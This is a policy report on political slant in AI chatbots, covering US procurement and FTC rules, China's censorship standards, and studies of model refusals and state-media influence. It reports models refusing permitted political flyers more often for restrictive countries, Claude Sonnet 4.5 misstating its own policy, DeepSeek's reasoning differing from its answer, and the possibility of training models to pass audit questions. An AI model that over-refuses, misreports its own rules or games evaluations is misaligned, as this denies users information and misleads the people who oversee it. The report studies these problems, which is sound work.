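In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objects mainly to self-assessment. An earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it for language models. Hickok also objects that complaints about bad answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is only partly right, because agencies must also set up their own reporting process for staff,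 though neither process shows the public what went wrong.

Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to amend them only where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, so Grok could remain in use until about March 2027 without the new terms. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing output that included claims about "white genocide" and Holocaust-denial talking points, but as of March 2026 the administration was expanding Grok's use. The order's wording applies to slants in either direction, but it has little effect if officials enforce it against only one.

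### From principles to contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, five days before the deadline. After heavy criticism from industry, it proposed a revised clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions.

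| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the principles | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure it | Ensure it |
| Forbidden ideology | DEI named as an example | "Ideological dogma" in general |
| Refusals | No refusals based on the company's own policies | Rule removed |
| Government's own bias tests | The government can keep its methods secret | It must reveal them if it penalises a contractor for bias |
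| Cost of removing a failed system | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Same, up to a cap agreed in advance |

The March draft went further than the executive order in two ways. It left out the exception for judgements that a user prompts or can see, and it barred systems from refusing requests because of company policy. For example, a system could not have refused a federal user's request because of a company rule against naming a preferred candidate. The draft didn't require companies to retrain their models.

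The government's own tests would address part of Hickok's objection, since vendors would no longer be the only judges. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train a model just to pass, but it also prevents a contractor from checking a bad result. The June requirement to reveal the method when it matters is therefore an improvement.

The stricter duty to "ensure" neutrality is harder to defend. A model's answers vary between attempts, and no developer can guarantee that none will ever favour a political side. Many contractors also use other companies' models, which they can't retrain. If officials took the word "ensure" literally, they could find a breach in almost any system, so enforcement would depend largely on which contractors they chose to test. The revised clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August 2026.

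### Hidden steering as deception

Procurement rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority that could extend to chatbots used by the general public, because section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the agency to explain when that law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI. The FTC announced a draft on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote (FTC, 2026), and its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register six days later.

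A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC applies that test to AI in three steps:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to do accurately what users ask.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect truthful answers and don't expect a hidden ideological goal.
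3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards such a goal, without adequate disclosure, is likely to deceive them.

The FTC gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) lists other motives the agency mentions, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences.

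Honest mistakes are different. A hallucination, which is a false statement that a model produces because of its technical limits, doesn't break the law by itself. A company could still get into trouble for understating how often its model hallucinates. Applied to a chatbot that answers questions about a tax cut, the draft seems to lead to these results:

| What the company does | Likely view under the draft |
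|---|---|
| Secretly trains the chatbot to favour the cut and advertises it as accurate | Deceptive |
| Sells a chatbot that misstates the deficit by mistake | Not deceptive in itself |
| Claims such mistakes are rare when it knows they are common | Possibly deceptive |
| Tells users prominently and repeatedly that the chatbot favours low taxes | Probably not deceptive |
| Mentions this only in its terms of service | Possibly deceptive |
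| Sells a chatbot with a lean that nobody intended | Outside the main theory, unless the company advertises neutrality |

A company could meet the federal government's purchasing requirements under Executive Order 14319, which accepts disclosure through technical documents, and still fall short of the FTC's standard. The FTC wants disclosure that changes what users expect, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent when the slant is more surprising.

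Grok's case shows how uncertain the standard is. Musk posted publicly that he would change an answer he disliked, so the change wasn't secret. But many Grok users wouldn't have seen the post, and a single post is hardly a persistent notice.

BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. It creates no new offence, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then reported that the FTC was processing the comments.

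### The dispute over Colorado

In its draft, the FTC singles out Colorado. The state's original AI Act required companies to avoid outputs that might contribute to a disparate impact, meaning that a decision harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed that law when the FTC published its draft. The FTC argues that the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, raises similar concerns because AI companies could be liable for discrimination by their customers and might respond by altering accurate outputs without telling users.

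Federal law overrides a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC says that a state law requiring companies to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with section 5. That is true, but it doesn't show that Colorado's law requires deception.

According to a joint comment by three digital rights groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, 2026), the new law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems not intended for such decisions. It requires documentation from developers and notices to the people affected. It also divides liability for discrimination that existing state law forbids. The law would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about tax policy.

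The FTC's own disclosure route also weakens its case. If a lender's AI tool adjusts its scores to avoid discrimination, the company can disclose this and comply with Colorado's law without misleading anyone. Arnold & Porter makes a similar point about state rules on transparency and discrimination, but adds that the FTC might rely on the obstruction argument instead. State liability could push developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to users. A court would need evidence that this happens, not just the agency's opinion that it might.

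The civil liberties organisation ACLU (2026) objects that the FTC treats discrimination as speech. Refusing someone a flat because of race is conduct, and a state can forbid it whether a person or a program makes the decision. An unregulated system also does not necessarily produce accurate results. ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured male candidates because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

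The two sides are partly talking about different products. A hiring tool's score can keep someone from getting a job, while a chatbot's answer about immigration expresses a view or reports a fact. A rule against discriminatory hiring needn't change how a chatbot answers questions about immigration, and evidence that chatbots lean left doesn't show that hiring laws make AI less accurate.

Supporting federal action on state laws doesn't always mean supporting the rest of the proposal. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) backs the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state rules, citing more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states. But the think tank opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the agency. In a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) similarly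 argue that replacing many regulators with one solves little if the new rules still burden expression.

### What have AI companies promised?

The FTC's deception theory depends on what users expect, and critics say the theory lacks evidence. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, points out that the draft documents no case of a company deceiving a consumer by trying to comply with a state AI law or civil rights protections. It also cites surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI.

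The first point is a serious gap in the case against state laws. The surveys are weaker evidence, because people who distrust AI for making mistakes may not suspect that a company has trained it to favour a party, and can still be misled by the slant.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that the draft's footnotes undermine its account of what companies promise. The footnotes show xAI marketing Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" and Anthropic marketing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which are different promises that customers choose between. The groups also argue that companies have no unaltered model to return to, because post-training always involves choices about values.

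The argument about post-training doesn't defeat the whole theory. If a company promised to treat both parties equally but instructed its staff to favour one, a court wouldn't need a neutral model for comparison. But the FTC infers a promise of political neutrality from much vaguer language, such as a claim that a product is helpful.

Earlier FTC cases concerned specific claims, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer and Workado's claims about the accuracy of its AI-text detector. Sayyed (2026), in comments on the website of the policy group TechFreedom, cites the same cases to support the draft's position that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. Critics mostly accept that position, and the disagreement is over how far the law reaches beyond specific, checkable claims.

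Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. They doubt the current government can judge accuracy fairly. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines don't cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says this conclusion isn't evidence-based. A chatbot that follows the WHO therefore contradicts a federal agency. A court wouldn't consider that deceptive, but the FTC chooses whom to investigate, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

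### The government as buyer and as regulator

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. OpenAI doesn't violate it by changing ChatGPT's political answers, but an official who forces the change might.

The government has more freedom when it buys a product than when it regulates one, because it can choose what its own staff use and what messages it adopts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models that the government buys. They object to applying its list of disfavoured ideas to the private market. The order itself says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private AI models work.

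The government's power as a buyer also has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require private groups to adopt its position on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the programme it was funding. By analogy, a clause that governs the version of a chatbot used by federal staff is legally safer than one that dictates what the company tells everyone else. At least for testing, GSA's March draft was the safer kind, because it covered the system as configured for government users.

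A government can also use its contracts to punish companies. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic later sued over its designation as a supply chain risk. The dispute was largely about limits on military use, so it isn't a clear example of retaliation for political answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF contrast Anthropic's treatment with that of xAI, which won a $200 million defence contract shortly after Grok's antisemitic posts. They expect the FTC to show similar favouritism in its enforcement.

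### Missouri's letters and informal pressure

Officials can influence a chatbot's answers without passing a law or winning a lawsuit. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to do this in July 2025 by sending AI companies letters about how their chatbots ranked presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the companies might have deceived consumers by advertising their products as neutral, a theory similar to the one the FTC proposed a year later.

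According to FIRE, Bailey threatened OpenAI with an investigation but no lawsuit followed, and he has since left office. FIRE believes the threat put considerable pressure on the company, though it doesn't identify an answer that changed as a result. No court ruled on whether the ranking was deceptive or the letter was lawful. Bailey would have struggled to prove his case, because the ranking depends partly on value judgements.

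The main precedent on threats of this kind is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the claim could go ahead. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, but they may not coerce a third party to punish or suppress views they dislike.

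Under that rule, a court would ask whether Bailey's letter was an argument or a threat. He was free to say that the ranking was wrong and to list Trump's achievements. His power to investigate made the letter more coercive than ordinary criticism, but a genuine investigation of false advertising is lawful, even if it demands documents. The answer would depend on the letter's wording and on whether there was evidence that companies had made false claims.

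An agency can also apply pressure through non-binding guidance. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" books. The commission couldn't prosecute anyone, but its notices led one distributor to stop selling the books. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that the FTC's statement could work the same way. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line between bias and its absence "may be difficult to draw", and a company that can't tell where the line is may avoid anything close to it.

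Two proposals would make such pressure easier to expose or challenge. FIRE wants officials to disclose their communications with AI companies about content. A bill from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech. Disclosure would help with private letters but would do little about a policy statement that is already public.

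### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All of this matters less if an AI's answer isn't speech in the constitutional sense. FIRE fears that officials could then dictate answers directly.

The companies' best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". It sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws. The ACLU argues that AI developers make similar choices when they write rules about which sources a model should trust and which requests it should refuse.

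An older ruling, *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), deals more directly with political slant. Pro-democracy writers in New York sued a Chinese search engine for leaving their work out of its US results. The federal court dismissed the case, treating the selection of results as protected editorial judgement. If courts treat a chatbot's selection of arguments the same way, a company can slant its answers for political reasons and the government can't order it to stop.

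The comparison isn't exact, because moderators and search engines deal with existing posts and pages, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences that nobody at the company has seen. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the judgement to an AI tool. The argument for protection is therefore stronger for a written rule, such as "present both sides on abortion", than for an answer the developer didn't expect.

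Lower courts haven't settled the question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a teenager's suicide after conversations with a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. The ACLU cites two later decisions that protected AI-generated political content, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in California and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) in Hawaii. Both involved people who used AI to make political satire, so each case had a human speaker with a message, and neither court decided who is speaking when ChatGPT ranks presidents.

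Users' rights may matter more than the machine's. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whatever its source. On that view, a government order to remove an answer restricts the person who asked, even if neither the model nor its developer counts as the speaker. This view still allows laws against fraud and other harms. The moral argument for permitting unfavoured answers also rests on the interests of the people asking.

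Courts apply an easier test to rules that require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product, and often allow them. They have been much more sceptical of rules that make companies give their views on contested political subjects. Publishing an existing system prompt seems to be a factual disclosure. A required notice that "this model puts equity before accuracy" seems closer to a contested view, because the company may deny that the two conflict.

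Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF therefore suggest that a requirement to publish system prompts might survive in court, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. However, a published prompt would expose an instruction to favour one party, but not a preference the model learned in training.

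## What happens when a state decides which political answers are allowed?

China has unusually detailed rules on what chatbots may say about politics, and it assesses many services before they reach the public. Chinese models refuse many questions about dissidents and protests, and they answer others using the government's wording. Some American models also sometimes avoid criticising governments that punish criticism, even when the user lives in another country.

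### China's interim measures

The Chinese central government set out the basic rules in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that builds a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. It bans incitement to subversion or separatism, and content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also bans obscenity and the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many democracies restrict too. The ban on harming the nation's image is especially broad because it could cover an accurate report of a government failure.

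The measures make the provider responsible for what its model writes. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Penalties range from warnings to suspension and criminal prosecution. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can call for "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking the service.

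The interim measures still apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 services that completed the filing process in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 for March and April. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a national AI law was still in preparation in July. It also reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a campaign against misuse. That campaign covered many kinds of violation, so we can't tell from the total how many cases involved political answers.

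### How the standard tests a model

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is much more specific about which answers a model may give than the phrase "core socialist values", which is too vague for an engineer to apply. The final text, in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard.

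The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them concern core socialist values, and the rest include discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. It sets these thresholds:

| What the company checks | Minimum test | Threshold | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | Reject the source if over 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" | Main text |
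| Filtered training data | 4,000 items, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable | Reference appendix |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main text, with the method in the appendix |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

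To pass the minimum test, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. Its answers must also avoid harming the national image. The safest way to answer a question about one-party rule without doing so is to repeat the official account. The standard therefore gives companies a strong reason to use official language, though it doesn't require it.

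Companies should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly, so new topics can become off limits without any change in the law.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the refusal rates are in an appendix for reference, so they are not legal quotas. But the standard is meant to support the filing process, and a company that ignored it would risk delaying its launch. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing so fiercely.

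### What Chinese chatbots refuse and what they answer

In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and to ChatGPT and Claude. The questions covered political dissent, territorial disputes, censorship and surveillance, and relations with the United States. Zhang recorded whether each chatbot answered, refused or changed the subject, and coded the tone and framing of the answers.

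None of the Chinese chatbots would describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the army crushed, or say how many people died. ChatGPT gave the Chinese government's figure of 241 alongside estimates of up to 10,000. When Zhang asked about differing views of the events, DeepSeek praised the Communist Party's development goals instead.

The Chinese chatbots answered other questions in official language, crediting President Xi Jinping with China's global rise and treating Taiwan as part of China. When asked why the Party suppresses dissent, DeepSeek said the Party restricts dissent only when stability or security is at risk, Doubao treated the question as misinformation, and Ernie denied that the Party suppresses dissent at all. DeepSeek gave a flattering portrait of Xi when asked to introduce him, but refused to answer a closely related question about why he was consolidating power.

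Zhang's labels for tone are less informative. Zhang coded ChatGPT's and Claude's answers as "negative" when they described widespread censorship under Xi, but an accurate answer about censorship will sound negative. ChatGPT also gave the Party credit for raising living standards. The study included only a few questions on each topic, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

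In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

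About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were about as accurate as the American ones when they answered at all.

Training data is another possible cause besides regulation. Chinese websites have been censored for decades, so models trained on them may never have seen some of the facts. If that were the main reason, the same model should be far more open in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap between models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence that weak technology doesn't explain it.

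ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the interim measures took effect, refused least. Its academic origins could also explain this, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish cause. The regulator's reports are more direct evidence. According to a CAC account of a 2025 enforcement campaign that Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

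### The Oversight Board's test

A restriction in one country could affect users everywhere if models learn to follow it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested for this. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and the tests included a Meta model, but the company had no role in the research.

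In March 2026, the researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI:

- Two asked for critical material: a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest.
- Two involved violence: an argument justifying it and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

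Half of the targets were in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The others were in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. With four targets in each place and five repetitions, 14,000 responses were possible (7 × 10 × 10 × 4 × 5), and the researchers obtained 13,524.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
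|---|---|---|
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

The main finding, that models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise restrictive governments as permissive ones, therefore applies only to the flyers and non-violent limericks. Models also differed widely, even when they came from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused at about the same rate for both groups (23% and 24%). The refusal rate rose from 1% for permissive places to 30% for restrictive ones with Gemini 3 Pro, from 0% to 30% with Llama 4 Maverick, and from 16% to 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

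When models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places and more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive ones. Advice against protesting does not necessarily mean that a model approves of the government. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. DeepSeek-V3, however, took a favourable view of China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its opinions about them.

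### Why would an American model refuse?

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor thinks it is fairly clear that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive countries. The Board's full report leaves the cause open.

Some refusals did mention local law. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, when it declined to write a flyer about the king. The researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. But the prompt mentioned a protest in Thailand and didn't say where the user was, so the model could reasonably have treated the user as someone there who might be arrested. Models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with concern for protesters' safety. Repeating the test with a sentence about where the user lives would show how much the missing location affected refusals.

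Company policy is another possible explanation, but the models' descriptions of such policies are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, saying that it couldn't do so for any political figure in any country. But it wrote one in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles. A company could still have caused the difference indirectly, by training the model to avoid anything that seems dangerous or sensitive.

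The results for Taiwan are the best sign that local law doesn't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for material criticising Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Much of what people write about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, so the model may have learned to treat the whole subject as sensitive. The most likely explanation for the Board's results is that training data associate certain places with danger, and that post-training turns some of those associations into refusals. Nobody has yet tested this by changing the data or the training.

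### How state media reach a model

A government can also influence a model by publishing a lot of text. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-scripted news 41 times as often as entries from Chinese-language Wikipedia in a widely used collection of web pages. Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

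That is compatible with *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, which found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages in another large collection. That audit counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself, which newspapers, apps and ordinary websites also republish. A developer that removed every state-owned website from its data would therefore still have many copies of the official wording.

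*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how Waight and colleagues, in one part of their study, compared 37 countries, each home to 70% of the speakers of a particular language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. These countries differ in other ways too, but the Chinese experiment supports the view that training data is a cause. The researchers suspect that most governments were trying to influence readers and affected the models by accident.

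Languages with little text online are especially exposed to state media, which supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the 136-country audit. Those figures count state media from any country, including some outlets with editorial independence, so they don't measure how much of the Uyghur text came from the Chinese government.

Among English-language web pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. They had good reasons to protect their work, but the remaining state media text was more one-sided. All state media together still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

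Developers can filter their data, though that also involves political judgement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda and filtered Russian text on certain topics more strictly. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the web gives a misleading picture of what Russian speakers think. That is a good reason to correct the imbalance, but the developers still have to decide which Russian opinions count as propaganda.

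### Do models favour their home countries?

Models do not always favour the country where their developer is based, even if state media and national rules both affect them. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate countries and six leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated China's president, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek's large amount of English training text may have offset some favouritism towards China.

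DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, than in English. Training data could explain this, but there were also signs of deliberate restrictions. Before rating Xi, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid commentary on his domestic policies, but it then answered that "we resolutely support" his leadership. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused its answer, so this is a clue to how DeepSeek was trained but doesn't prove that it was given such an instruction.

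*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and the laws it must follow. A Chinese model that praises Xi in Chinese may do so for all three reasons, and outsiders can rarely separate them.

### India's complaint about Gemini

Elected governments also object to particular answers. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and several criminal provisions. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

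On 1 March, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Start-ups objected, and Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms. Two weeks later, the ministry replaced it with a version that didn't require permission.

Meanwhile, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India, where a general election was about to begin. The minister's complaint may not have been the reason, because Google had announced similar limits for its chatbot in December 2023. Either way, Indian voters lost answers about every party, including answers that had nothing to do with Modi.

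One part of the complaint was reasonable. Users pointed out that Gemini was more guarded when they asked the same question about Donald Trump, and a company whose chatbot treats leaders differently should be able to explain why. But Gemini had attributed the accusation to experts instead of making it itself. If that were a crime, a chatbot could not legally report that a prime minister has critics.

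India's response was much easier to reverse than China's system. Companies could object in public, and the ministry withdrew its permission requirement within weeks. A Chinese chatbot company that disputes a forbidden topic has no comparable way to get the ban lifted.

### What a ban costs

When a state forbids political answers, people lose access to facts as well as opinions. Many of Pan and Xu's questions only asked who someone was or what had happened. One was about the journalist Gao Yu, and a correct answer had to mention her arrest. A rule against harming the nation's image gives a company a reason to leave out the arrest, even though the same rules call for accuracy.

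The company also has little reason to take the user's side. If its chatbot gives a forbidden answer, the regulator may suspend the service, whereas a user who gets an evasive reply can only complain. China's 5% limit on unnecessary refusals partly corrects this imbalance, but it applies only to questions the company has already put on the permitted list.

US purchasing rules share one weakness with China's measures, since "ideological dogma" is about as vague as "harming the nation's image". But the US rules apply only to what the government buys, while China's measures cover every service offered to the mainland public and provide for action against foreign services that don't comply. Users in mainland China therefore have no lawful uncensored version to switch to.

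Disclosure rules differ even more, because they let a company keep its slant if it tells users about it. In China, a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party would be illegal even if the company disclosed this on its home page.

However, companies can't disclose a slant they haven't noticed. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the US Federal Trade Commission's worry about secret ideological training speculative, and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board actually found. If those refusals came from patterns in training data, the companies may not have known about them. They could have found the slant by asking their models for the same flyer about two different kings.

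## What other rules could govern political slant?

A government can regulate how companies disclose, test or limit political answers without deciding which view a chatbot should favour. It can also leave that choice to users. Each approach catches some kinds of slant and misses others, and officials or companies could abuse any of them.

### Publishing instructions and training data

A disclosure law could require a company to publish its chatbot's system prompt, the rules it trains the model to follow, and a summary of the training data. Some companies already publish part of this. OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, commits it to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". Anthropic publishes a similar document, Claude's constitution, and xAI has published Grok's prompts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary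 of their training data.

A consumer protection agency could enforce such a law, because a company that publishes one prompt and uses another has made a false statement about its product. The agency would need to inspect the company's records, since a chatbot's own account of its instructions is unreliable.

Publication is best at exposing a slant that comes from written instructions. When xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, anyone could read the instruction and connect it with the posts that followed. But a company that wanted to hide a slant could leave it out of the prompt and put it into the training examples. Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 to the left by training it on workplace advice, which a summary of training data would probably list as business material.

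A published prompt may not explain a chatbot's choice of sources either. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (rsokolsnyder, 2026) describes a study of the web searches ChatGPT ran to answer questions about political leaders. ChatGPT often opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it, and when the researchers asked it to assess its sources, it usually rated Wikipedia untrustworthy. Its ratings were consistent across repeated tests, so it had probably learned in training which sources to trust. The post argues for judging neutrality by accuracy and openness about sources instead of distance from a political centre. This avoids defining the centre, but a chatbot can name all its sources and still take them from one side.

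Published rules are also easier for officials to attack. A minister who dislikes a rule on presenting both sides of the abortion debate would know exactly which sentence to complain about, though the public could at least see if the company then changed it.

### Independent audits

An audit tests the answers, so it can catch a slant whatever the cause. An outside body writes the questions, puts them to the product people use, and publishes the questions, answers and scoring method so others can repeat the test. Anthropic has published its own test and is working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression. This is less than a full independent audit, because a company that invites its reviewers can stop inviting those who criticise it.

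If companies know the questions in advance, they can train their models to pass. An auditor could publish half the questions beforehand and the rest with the results. If a chatbot scored 95% on the first half and 75% on the second, its company probably trained it to pass the first half.

An audit can miss a slant on any subject it leaves out, and whoever chooses the subjects can influence the result. A government could appoint friendly auditors, or a party could pay for a test on its favourite issues. The results would be harder to manipulate if opposing parties proposed equal numbers of questions and auditors reported each topic separately. A regulator could require audits of large services without setting a pass mark, which would leave companies free to keep a slant that the public knows about.

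### Letting users choose

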